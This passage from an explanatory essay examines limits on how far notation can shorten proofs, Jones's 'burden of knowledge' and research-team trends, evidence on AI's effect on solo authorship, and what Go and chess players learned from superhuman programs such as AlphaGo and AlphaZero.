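3. After 20 such lemmas, of two steps each, the jump is 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576. One more step, starting from 1, finishes the proof.

The logician Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that people can always rewrite a proof in pure logic without its lemmas. Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov later showed how much longer this can make the proof, as Aryal (2026) recounts in *Studying proof data with proof theory*. In the example above, the increase is a single exponential, since n lemmas replace 2<sup>n</sup> steps. With more complicated lemmas, the increase can exceed 2 to the power 2<sup>n</sup>, or any taller tower of exponentials of fixed height. *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026) restates Orevkov's result, in which a tower of fixed height bounds the length of the proofs with lemmas, while the shortest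 proofs without lemmas outgrow every such tower.

### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987 the philosopher George Boolos published an example in which even lemmas are not enough without a new kind of concept. It uses a function f of two whole numbers and has five premises:

1. f(n, 1) = 2 for every n.
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2.
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).
4. The number 1 has a certain property, D.
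5. If any number x has D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. It may look obvious, since D passes from each number to the next, but f grows extraordinarily fast:

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1, x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| f(2, x) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| f(3, x) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| f(4, x) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |

A tower of five twos already has 19,729 digits, and f(5, 5) is far larger than anything in the table.

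First-order logic lets people make statements about all numbers, but not about all properties or sets of numbers. A first-order proof has to reach f(5, 5) more or less by starting at 1 and applying the fifth premise repeatedly. Boolos proved that in a standard first-order system, the number of symbols in any such proof is at least the value of an exponential tower of 65,536 twos. He described writing it out as "well beyond the bounds of physical possibility", as quoted in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025).

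Second-order logic also allows statements about all sets of numbers, and with them the proof takes a page or two. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains a number, also contains the next one. N is the set of numbers that belong to every inductive set.

1. By the fourth and fifth premises, the numbers with property D form an inductive set, so every member of N has D.
2. N is itself inductive, so it contains 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.
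3. Every entry in the first row of the table is in N, because the row starts with 2 and each entry adds 2 to the one before.
4. If every entry in one row is in N, so is every entry in the next. The next row also starts with 2, and by the third premise each later entry is an entry from the row above.
5. So every row lies in N, including the fifth. Hence f(5, 5) is in N and has D.

Ketland divides a similar argument into fourteen lemmas, which the proof assistant Isabelle quickly verifies. According to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), no first-order lemma could do the same job, because the lemma needed is about properties and first-order logic can't express it.

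A reader who follows the five steps understands the result and can see at once that f(6, 6) and f(1,000, 1,000) also have D. The argument is barely longer for those cases, although the first-order proof becomes unimaginably longer.

### Stronger systems

Kurt Gödel had announced a general theorem of this kind in 1936. It compares a series of systems of arithmetic, where the first allows reasoning about numbers, the second adds sets of numbers, the third adds sets of those sets, and so on. Let f be any function that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows. For any two neighbouring systems, some statements have a shortest proof of length n in the stronger system and a shortest proof longer than f(n) in the weaker one.

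A sentence about its own proofs illustrates how this can happen. Let G be the statement "G has no proof in first-order arithmetic of fewer than 10<sup>100</sup> symbols". If G had such a proof, G would be false, and first-order arithmetic could also refute it by checking that proof, so arithmetic would be inconsistent. If arithmetic is consistent, then, G is true and has no short proof. It does have a long proof, which consists of checking every text of fewer than 10<sup>100</sup> symbols and finding that none proves G. In a stronger system that can prove first-order arithmetic consistent, the reasoning in this paragraph becomes a short proof of G.

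Gödel measured the length of a proof in steps, and he never published a proof of his theorem. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, reports that later logicians proved it for length measured in symbols. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof for steps in arithmetic with the usual symbols for addition and multiplication.

The theorem applies again at each level, so no system is the last one worth moving to. But each stronger system assumes more, and people need some reason to trust the new assumptions. G is also an artificial statement that a logician built to have long proofs, so the theorem does not imply that a stronger system would shorten the proofs people or machines usually produce.

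### Pigeons and holes

A less contrived example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Many programs that solve logic puzzles use a rule called resolution, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow exponentially with the number of holes, a result that *The Cook-Reckhow definition* (2019) calls a breakthrough. Raz's *P ≠ NP, Propositional Proof Complexity, and Resolution Lower Bounds* surveys proofs that the length stays exponential in a fixed power of n with any number of pigeons, even a billion for 100 holes.

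The computer scientist Stephen Cook kept resolution but allowed new definitions. If five pigeons fit into four holes, one to a hole, we could remove the fifth pigeon, move any pigeon still in the fourth hole into the fifth pigeon's old hole, and close the fourth hole. Four pigeons would then fit into three holes. Repeating this leaves two pigeons in one hole, which is impossible. At each stage, Cook's new definitions describe where the pigeons are after the move. *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (2022) gives the proof's length for n holes as about n<sup>4</sup> lines, up to a constant factor. Doubling the number of holes multiplies that length by about 16, while it roughly squares the length of a proof that grows as 2<sup>n</sup>.

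Proofs can also be shortened without new definitions. Samuel Buss found proofs of the pigeonhole principle of manageable length by formalising how people count in a richer system. But extra vocabulary has to suit the problem. *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* (2026) studies a version of resolution that can also express whether the number of true statements in a group is odd or even. Even then, proofs stay exponentially long for a form of the principle in which each hole has a binary number.

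### Texts and theorems that stay long

All these examples have a pattern that a good definition can capture, but most texts have none. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits, and fewer than 2<sup>n−10</sup> strings are more than ten bits shorter. Since each short string can stand for only one long string, any notation shortens fewer than one string in 1,000 by more than ten bits, and leaves the rest about as long as before or makes them longer.

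Aksenov and colleagues prove a version of this for named passages. Suppose a text uses two letters whose order matters, and people may name one passage of each length. However well they choose the passages, nearly all long texts shrink by less than a factor of nine. If they may name more passages of each length, the limit is higher but still constant, unless the number of names grows exponentially with the length of the passages.

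Some theorems also have short statements but long proofs. In any sufficiently rich system, whatever limit on proof length a program calculates from the length of a statement, some theorem's shortest proof exceeds it. Otherwise, a program could decide whether any statement has a proof by checking every text up to the limit, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every statement. A stronger system may shorten those proofs, but it has other theorems with the same problem. Calude and Staiger (2022), who study this gap in *Long and short proofs*, add that a theorem with a long proof can still be unimportant or even trivial.

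The mathematics people have written looks much more like numerals than like random text. Aksenov and colleagues measured about 460,000 definitions and theorems in mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Some entries rest on about 300 layers of earlier ones. A typical entry is about 50 to 120 words and symbols long at nearly every layer, but its length roughly doubles with each layer when it is fully written out in basic terms. Written out this way, the longest entry would take about 10<sup>104</sup> symbols, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

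Mathlib shows that notation has brought enormous arguments within reach. However, it is a poor sample of what machines may prove, because people wrote it, and they tend to finish and publish the mathematics they have managed to compress. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests that machines will have to keep to compressible mathematics too, since even one a billion times faster than a person could not handle a proof of 10<sup>100</sup> steps. This limit rules out the most extreme proofs, but a machine can manage many that are still too long for people. The paper also notes that reusable lemmas seem harder to achieve in analysis, the field that grew out of calculus, than in algebra, so how far notation can shorten reasoning may depend on the subject.

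### Finding a definition and learning it

A short proof is useful only once someone finds it. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave Boolos's problem to several automatic theorem provers that work in higher-order logic, where the short proof exists. None of them could solve it unaided. The researchers then supplied two definitions, one for an inductive set and one for pairs of numbers whose value under f lies in the smallest such set. With these, the prover E found its own lemmas and a short proof in 13.8 seconds of computing time. With the two definitions combined into one, it took about 0.3 seconds. *Automation of Boolos' Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Isabelle, whose automatic search succeeds only when given a definition.

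In this problem, finding the right concept was harder than reasoning with it. But these provers search by fixed rules, and their designers had mostly left out ways to introduce new lemmas and definitions. Language models have read many definitions written by people, so the result is weak evidence about them. Benzmüller and colleagues also think the two definitions follow a general recipe, which a program could try whenever a problem defines a function step by step.

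In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. If the time grew only in proportion to n or n<sup>2</sup>, he wrote, machines could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved Gödel's claim that the time must grow at least about as fast as n, which doesn't rule out the growth rates he hoped for. A method that fast would imply that P equals NP, which is an open question.

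Once someone has found a definition, everyone who wants to use it has to learn it. The mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved that every whole number is the sum of at most four squares. For example, 347 is 17<sup>2</sup> + 7<sup>2</sup> + 3<sup>2</sup>. If every square had its own sign, nobody would ever need more than four signs to write a number, but they would have a great many signs to memorise:

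| Notation | Signs to learn for numbers below a million | Most signs in one number | Signs to learn for numbers below a trillion | Most signs in one number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tally marks | 1 | 999,999 | 1 | about a trillion |
| A sign for each power of ten | 6 | 54 | 12 | 108 |
| Ordinary digits | 10 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| A sign for each square | 999 | 4 | 999,999 | 4 |

The signs for squares give the shortest numbers but make the worst notation, because all the effort saved in writing goes into learning the signs. A definition saves more effort than it takes to learn only if people use it often enough, and it becomes a single chunk only after practice. Mathematical notation has worked so well because ten digits serve for every number and the idea of an inductive set serves for thousands of theorems. A proof that needs a hundred new definitions, none of them useful elsewhere, could be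 short and still take months to understand.

### How much machine reasoning could shrink

The theorems refute one form of the argument for a ceiling. **No constant factor limits how large an argument people can follow with better notation**, as Boolos's example proves. But notation doesn't make anyone read faster. At 238 words a minute, a 500-word version of his proof takes about two minutes to read, like any other text of that length. A constant-factor limit may therefore still hold for how fast people take in an argument once the best notation has shortened it, and whether they can keep up then depends on how long the shortened argument is.

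Early measurements suggest that machines could shorten their proofs more than they do. Aryal compared about 143,000 proofs from mathlib with about 26,000 from a library written by an OpenAI model. For each proof, he calculated how much its author could shorten it by naming every repeated passage worth naming. The mathlib proofs achieved 73% of this reduction and the OpenAI proofs 31%. Much of the gap comes from automatic procedures that write repetitive passages into proofs. Among proofs that use none of these procedures, the figures were 86% and 55%. Intermediate claims made 40% of the OpenAI proofs longer than they would have been without them, compared with 13% of the mathlib proofs.

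But the unused savings were small. Naming every worthwhile repeat would have cut the length of only 1.1% of the OpenAI proofs by half or more. None of Aryal's collections had savings close to those in Boolos's examples. In mathlib, 74% of intermediate claims were used just once, so they organised proofs without shortening them.

But Aryal counted only identical passages. Most lemmas that mathematicians value are general statements that they apply to different cases, such as "if the set contains x, it contains x + 2". His method would not shorten the earlier million-step proof if it were written out in full, because each step is about a different number. Nobody has yet measured general lemmas on this scale.

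Researchers could test how much machine reasoning can shrink by taking machine-made proofs of many lengths, regardless of how interesting or tidy they are. People and AI systems would rewrite each proof as briefly as they could, using any general lemmas and new definitions they liked. The researchers would then count everything a trained reader has to take in, including the new definitions, and compare it with the original length. If proofs that were originally 1,000 times longer still left about 1,000 times as much to read after rewriting, notation would shorten that kind of reasoning only by a constant factor. If they left only twice as much, notation could offset most of the growth in what machines write.

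A single proof is little evidence either way, even one as long as the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician at Anthropic found that proof with Claude and released it in November 2026, and a much shorter version appeared within days. A short version settles the question for that proof, but failing to find one would not, because no program can find the shortest form of every text. For example, someone who knew only the proof system called resolution would have had good reason to think, wrongly, that the pigeonhole principle had no short proof.

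## Whether the cost of learning outruns the tools

A short proof is quick to understand only for readers who already know its definitions. Every generation starts out knowing no mathematics, and each has more definitions to learn than the last. If the amount to learn grows faster than tools speed up learning, newcomers will take longer and longer to reach the frontier of a field, even if humans are capable of understanding everything there. The economist Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University calls this growing load the burden of knowledge.

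### Studying longer, specialising or working in teams

Newcomers can respond to a growing body of knowledge by studying for longer, which leaves them fewer years for research. They can also specialise more narrowly, but then they need colleagues who know the rest. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but they needed a third engineer, Federico Faggin, because neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip.

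Jones's model pictures the knowledge behind a field, such as aircraft design, as a circle. Its depth, D, is how much there is to learn all the way round, and a person's breadth, b, is the share of the circle they master. Their education costs:

E = (b × D)<sup>ε</sup>

The exponent ε (epsilon) is how steeply the cost rises with the amount learned. In the model, people spend a constant share of their lifetime income on education, so this spending, E, grows as fast as the economy's productivity, X. Depth grows as X<sup>δ</sup>, where δ (delta) is how quickly progress adds to what newcomers must learn. Breadth, b, is therefore proportional to X<sup>1/ε − δ</sup>, and people's knowledge becomes narrower only if δ is greater than 1/ε. Each project needs knowledge from the whole circle, so a team needs about 1/b members.

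Suppose that ε is 1, so learning twice as much costs twice as much, and that productivity doubles. People can now afford to learn twice as much. If depth has also doubled, each person still covers the same share of the field. If depth has quadrupled, each person learns twice as much as before but covers half the share of the field, so a team of two has to become a team of four.

By the same equation, a tool that lets people learn twice as much for the same effort doubles their breadth once. Breadth then shrinks at the old rate unless the tool keeps improving.

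### What patents and prizes show

Jones tested the model on 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. Patents don't give inventors' ages, so he searched a public website by name and postcode and found birth dates for 56,281 people.

| Measure | Trend |
|---|---|
| Age at first patent | Up 0.66 years per decade |
| Specialisation | Up about 6% per decade |
| Inventors per patent | Up from 1.73 to 2.33 over the whole period, or about 13% per decade |

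An earlier version of the study, *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2005), estimated growth of 17% per decade for US teams alone. Jones measured specialisation by how often lone inventors switched technical fields between consecutive patents, since switching is harder for people with narrow expertise.

He also compared fields, estimating the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Where knowledge was deeper, teams were larger and lone inventors switched fields less often. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, and patents for amusement devices had 1.41. Yet in 31 of 36 fields, the average age at first patent was about 29. Jones's model predicts this. If one field demanded longer study for the same income, people would avoid it until those who remained earned more. People in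 deeper fields therefore specialise more narrowly instead of studying for longer.

The inventors whose ages Jones found were disproportionately people working independently, because patents listed postcodes only for inventors who had not yet signed over their rights, usually to an employer. The trends in team size and specialisation also held within this group.

*Age and Great Invention*, another of Jones's studies, found that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors did their best-known work also rose, by about six years over the twentieth century. They started later and did not make up for it by producing more after early middle age. Someone whose most creative years end at 50 loses nearly a quarter of them by starting at 30 instead of 24.

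The teams that write research papers have grown too. In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi published a study of about 20 million papers and 2 million patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. Teams grew in nearly every field of science, engineering and social science. The members of a large team may understand their subject collectively, but each member understands a smaller part of it.

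### Eighteen times as many researchers

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured research productivity, which they defined as the growth rate of whatever the research improves divided by the number of researchers. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. But keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its former level. For the US economy as a whole, they found that research productivity halved about every 13 years.

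We can also use these figures to estimate roughly how much better chips help engineers design the next ones. There were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, and each needed about 15% more researchers than the one before, which compounds to about 18 times as many over the whole period. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would have taken about 15% longer than the last. This corresponds to a p of about 0.8 in the equation dH/dt = r × H<sup>p</sup>, which describes how ability H grows when tools help improve tools.

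This result gives both sides some support. The gains did compound and showed no sign of reaching a limit. But p was below 1, so chips kept improving exponentially only because companies kept adding people. The result is also about transistors and doesn't show how much the engineers understood.

Measured research productivity depends on how progress is counted. Bloom and his colleagues counted percentage growth, so going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 was as much progress as going from a billion to two billion. If they had counted transistors added per researcher, productivity would have soared. Percentages are the better measure for judging whether people can keep up with machines that double at regular intervals, but they are a strict standard for human learning, since nobody expects a student to double what they know every two years.

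### Nobody has seen the trend without the tools

All these trends continued while researchers gained computers, databases and, near the end of Jones's patent data, web search. This is strong evidence against the most hopeful version of the compounding view, in which better tools soon let each newcomer reach the frontier earlier and know more of it. Engelbart expected real gains to be obvious, but these records show no obvious gains.

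But the trends don't show that the tools failed, because Jones measured the growth of the burden minus whatever relief the tools gave. If the age at first patent would have risen by two years per decade without computers, for example, then computers prevented two-thirds of the increase. The tools may also have added to the burden. A database saves a chemist days in the library, but the chemist has to learn to use it, and it also helps thousands of other chemists publish more for everyone to read.

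In a talk published as the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones notes that statistical software can analyse a million observations in seconds, while the same calculation by hand would take a lifetime. Data analysis is a large part of economists' work, yet Jones doubts that their understanding of the economy now advances ten times faster, though he admits that this is hard to measure. Economists still have to think of a good question and a convincing way to answer it.

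He also described a study by Hill and colleagues, which found that the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact their new papers tend to have. This penalty was steeper in the 1990s than in the 1970s, and steeper again in the 2010s. Changing fields therefore became harder over these decades, even though nearly every researcher had a search engine by the 2010s and could look things up easily.

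### Other explanations for the same trends

New theories can reduce how much people must learn by replacing old ones. Astronomy students learn that planets move in ellipses and can skip the system of circles on circles that Ptolemy used to predict their positions. In Jones's model, δ can be negative if new ideas replace or simplify old ones, and he names scientific revolutions as a possible escape from the burden.

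But old theories often survive. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics before Einstein's, because Newton's is simpler and almost exact at everyday speeds. Anyone who overturns a theory usually has to master it first, to show that the new one does better. Some knowledge does get replaced, but Jones's data suggest that replacement did not outweigh accumulation between 1975 and 1999. If the amount to learn had been shrinking, longer study should have made inventors broader. Instead, they started later and switched fields less.

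People can also use knowledge without learning it. A biologist can buy an electron microscope without being able to build one, and a programmer needs to know little about how chips are made. This reduces how much people have to learn, probably by a lot, but it increases what they can do more than what they understand. When the microscope produces an odd image, somebody has to know enough to tell whether the sample or the instrument caused it.

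Populations have also aged, which would raise the average age of high achievers even if nobody needed longer to learn. This could account for part of the six-year rise. But ageing would not make people in their twenties less productive, and *Age and Great Invention* found that innovators had become especially unproductive at young ages. Jones's patent trend also covers only people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35. Ageing does not obviously explain why expertise has narrowed, either.

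The habits of universities and grant committees can't explain all of the growth in teams, because inventors' teams grew in all 36 technical fields, and among patents owned by companies and governments as well as by individuals. Within academic science, credit doesn't appear to favour teams. Andalón, de Fontenay and colleagues (2024), in *The Rise of Teamwork and Career Prospects in Academic Science*, conclude that the field still mostly rewards individuals, and that many junior scientists leave as a result. Funding is a more plausible cause, since large grants and expensive equipment both require large groups.

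The hardest explanation to rule out is that people found the easy ideas first, which economists call "fishing out". In Jones's equation for economic growth, fishing out and the burden of knowledge have the same effect, so either could explain the fall in research productivity. Inventors' careers provide a better test. If good ideas had become rarer, inventors should have waited longer between patents, but Jones reports that these gaps were short and did not lengthen. This is only moderate evidence against fishing out, because inventors may have kept up the pace by patenting smaller ideas.

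The collapse of the Soviet Union provided something closer to an experiment. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely cut off from the West, and after 1990 their results suddenly became available there. In 2016 the economists Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis reported that teams of authors then grew more in the branches of mathematics where Soviet researchers had been strongest than in other branches. An ageing population or a general change in funding would not explain this difference, because either would have affected the other branches too. This is the best evidence that extra knowledge itself leads people to work in teams, though it comes from one subject and one unusual event.

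What tools can do depends on which explanation is right. If learning is the obstacle, a better teacher would help people understand more. If good ideas are scarce, a machine that searches for them would speed up discovery, but people might understand no more than before.

### Working alone again

In his April talk, Jones said he expects AI to make research teams smaller. Researchers look for colleagues partly to fill gaps in their own knowledge, and an AI system that has read almost everything can fill some of those gaps. But he expects bottlenecks to limit the gain. If AI did half of all research tasks instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast, which is also what Amdahl's law gives. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes a similar model, in which AI agents that work ten times faster reduce the best team size for one large project from 100 people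 to 18. Even then, total human effort grows in proportion to the size of the project.

The decline in single-authored papers has recently reversed. Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, counted authors on about three million papers on arXiv, a preprint server where researchers post work before or without journal publication.

| Period | Papers with one author |
|---|---|
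| 2015 | 20.6% |
| 2020 | 13.9% |
| 2024 | 10.9% |
| 2025 | 11.2% |
| January to March 2026 | 12.9% |
| April to June 2026 | 14.1% |
| July to September 2026 | 17.0% |

By the third quarter of 2026, the share had regained about three-fifths of what it lost over the previous decade. It rose in all eight of the server's subject areas. Alsudais did not test whether AI was the cause. Because the figures count papers rather than people, a few authors who post very often can raise the share. In October 2026 the server began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month, which may lower the share again.

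Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, also followed individual researchers, using a database of more than 300 million works. In 23 of 26 fields, the trend in single-author papers turned upward or fell less steeply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The change was weak or absent in chemistry and in physics and astronomy, where researchers depend on laboratories and large instruments. The change also appeared among authors who had never published alone. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing co-authors who used to write, code and analyse data, though Matsui stresses that the evidence is only a correlation.

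Matsui found no sign that people working alone were also moving into new fields, as we would expect if AI were reducing the burden of knowledge. Authors who wrote alone after 2022 stayed as close to their earlier subjects as those who kept writing with others, and their papers covered a 23% narrower range. Some of them may always have had narrower interests, but these findings don't suggest that AI has broadened their interests.

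Some of the help seems to be with language. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) found that average team size in the journal PLOS ONE fell between 2022 and 2025 only when the first author was not a native English speaker. These authors may no longer need a colleague to correct their English. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, studied 144,930 papers with at least two authors and found that those with more signs of AI-assisted writing tended to have smaller and less experienced teams. The software that detects these signs can also pick up differences in how well authors write English.

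Other evidence points towards larger teams. Nature's *Could small-team science be dying out?* (2026) reports that papers with one or two authors make up a rapidly shrinking share of the Nature Index, which covers selected leading journals. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) argues that people can also be tempted into bigger projects when the work takes less time. If AI halves the hours of human help needed per data set, but a team then studies three times as many, it needs 50% more help than before.

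Fourie's *AI and the Research Team* found no detectable effect of AI on team size up to the end of 2025. Fourie's model predicts that teams will first grow and then shrink as AI takes over more tasks. If researchers adopt AI widely enough, teams should start shrinking in about 2027 or 2028, first in subjects such as number theory and theoretical computer science, where none of the work is physical.

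There is also some evidence that AI speeds up careers. A 2026 Nature study by Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed more than 41 million papers, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026). Junior scientists who used AI became established research leaders nearly 1.5 years sooner than those who didn't, according to e-mc2.gr's *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*. The most ambitious scientists may have been the first to adopt AI, which could explain some of this difference, and scientists can lead a research group sooner without understanding their field sooner. The study also found that AI use narrowed the range of topics scientists studied by 4.63%, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*.

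### What would have to reverse

Even a large improvement may only delay these trends. The table shows how long each of three single improvements would last if the old trend then continued. The second row uses the rule from Jones's model that halving everyone's breadth doubles team size.

| Single improvement | Trend that works against it | Time until the trend cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers start 1.5 years earlier | Age at first patent rises 0.66 years per decade | About 23 years |
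| People learn twice as much for the same effort | Patent teams grow 35% in 24 years | About 56 years |
| Each researcher becomes twice as productive | US research productivity halves every 13 years | 13 years |

A constant-factor gain can therefore be worth having for a whole career, but the compounding view holds only if the trend reverses and keeps moving in the new direction.

The share of papers with one author is the wrong trend to watch, even though it has changed the most. It could return to 20.6%, or rise far above it, because people give machines the work they used to give colleagues. Research productivity has a similar problem, since machines could raise it while people understand less.

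Age and breadth together are a better measure. At Jones's rates, age at first patent rises by 0.66 years and specialisation by 6% each decade, and tools would have to offset both to stop things getting worse. Reversing the twentieth century's delay in great achievements would mean lowering the age at which people make them by about six years. The compounding view would gain support only if newcomers reached the frontier earlier each decade, by a growing margin, and also found it easier to change fields. The penalty for moving into an unfamiliar area should then fall back towards its 1970s level.

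Publication records would still not be enough, because someone can now publish in a field they barely know. Researchers would also need a kind of trial that Engelbart's tools never had. It would measure how long newcomers take to be able to explain a recent result without help from an AI, and compare groups that start five years apart.

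## What people have learned from machines that outplay them

Board games come close to such a trial. Programs have outplayed the best people at chess for about 20 years and at Go since 2016. Players study with these programs and then compete without them, and databases record every move. Researchers can therefore judge what people have learned by how well they play unaided.

### Go after AlphaGo

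In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined how professionals played before and after that match. They analysed 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

The scores for players' moves came from KataGo, another superhuman program. For each position, KataGo picked its best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. The player's score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's gave 52%, the player scored 97.

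Go players' scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, as strong programs became available. After AlphaGo, players also began playing new sequences earlier in the game. Before then, the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game had been coming later and later as the record of old games grew. Novel moves improved the most. They had scored about 0.6 points below familiar moves, but the difference fell to about 0.1.

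To test whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves, Shin and colleagues removed the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still showed the improvement. So did moves 21 to 50, when players could not have memorised the best reply in most games because 99% had reached a new sequence by move 21. Copying still played some part. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program. KataGo may also give higher scores to players who imitate its style without knowing the reasons for it.

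The best evidence that the programs caused the improvement comes from a study of Go players who could not use a free program when it came out because they were serving in the South Korean army. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) recounts that these players did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The paper also cites work by Choi and colleagues, who found that the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years.

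### Why chess changed less

Bilalić and colleagues looked for a similar jump in chess, using 11.6 million moves by elite players from 1985 to 2021. The top 20 players began to improve in the mid-1990s, when home computers became strong enough to help them, and levelled off in the early 2010s. The best players under 20 improved suddenly around 1999. The top players did not visibly improve when programs based on neural networks arrived in the late 2010s.

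Magnus Carlsen, the world champion at the time, called DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero his "hero" and began giving up pieces more often for long-term advantages. He went unbeaten for 125 games from 2018 to 2020. But a chess engine rated his moves in those years no better than his moves at his peak in 2012 and 2013.

Chess players may have had less left to learn. They had already trained for a decade with engines much stronger than themselves, and the neural-network engines added fewer than 30 rating points. In Go, the best program before AlphaGo was far weaker than the top professionals, so players suddenly had a superhuman program to learn from. Faster games and the pandemic may also have hidden some improvement in chess.

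### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Players in these studies mostly learned by looking at a program's moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas inside AlphaZero that people did not have, and then teach those ideas to people.

AlphaZero turns each chess position into long lists of numbers, called activations. It also searches through possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a direction in the activations, v, that separated them:

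v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is the list of activations at one step of the preferred line, z⁻ is the list at the same step of a worse line, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The condition had to hold at every step. Among the directions that met it, the method favoured those with few non-zero entries, so that each would represent one idea. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

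Most of these candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them:

1. **Teachability.** They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It had to learn more than it did from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
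2. **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. In one surviving example, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king so much that White could later sacrifice the queen, which would otherwise have lost the game.

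Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before instruction | Solved after instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
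| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did worse on two and stayed level on three. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant, but a simple count of improvements and declines is less convincing. If each of the ten changes had been equally likely to go either way, eight or more would have been improvements about one time in 18.

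The larger problem is that no grandmasters studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, although the AI student had done so. The players may have learned only to look for strange moves, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they argue that players this strong already look for unusual ideas. They call the study a proof of concept.

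Even if the grandmasters did get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, that is only part of understanding a concept. Nobody tested whether they could explain the concept to another player or use it in a tournament. The researchers struggled to put the concepts into words without oversimplifying them.

### Whether the gap narrowed

Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. If the weaker player's rating is d points lower, their expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

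1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Bilalić and colleagues put the rating gap between the best chess engines and the best human players at about 700 points after engines began using neural networks. With that gap, a person would score fewer than two points in 100 games.

Carlsen still leads the human list, but his rating has fallen from 2,872 in 2019 to 2,804, his lowest since 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). In February 2026, CCRL (2026), a group that tests engines, rated Stockfish 18 at 4,103 in Fischer Random, a form of chess with a shuffled starting position. On a separate list for fast games, *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, even the fifth-placed engine is rated 3,722.

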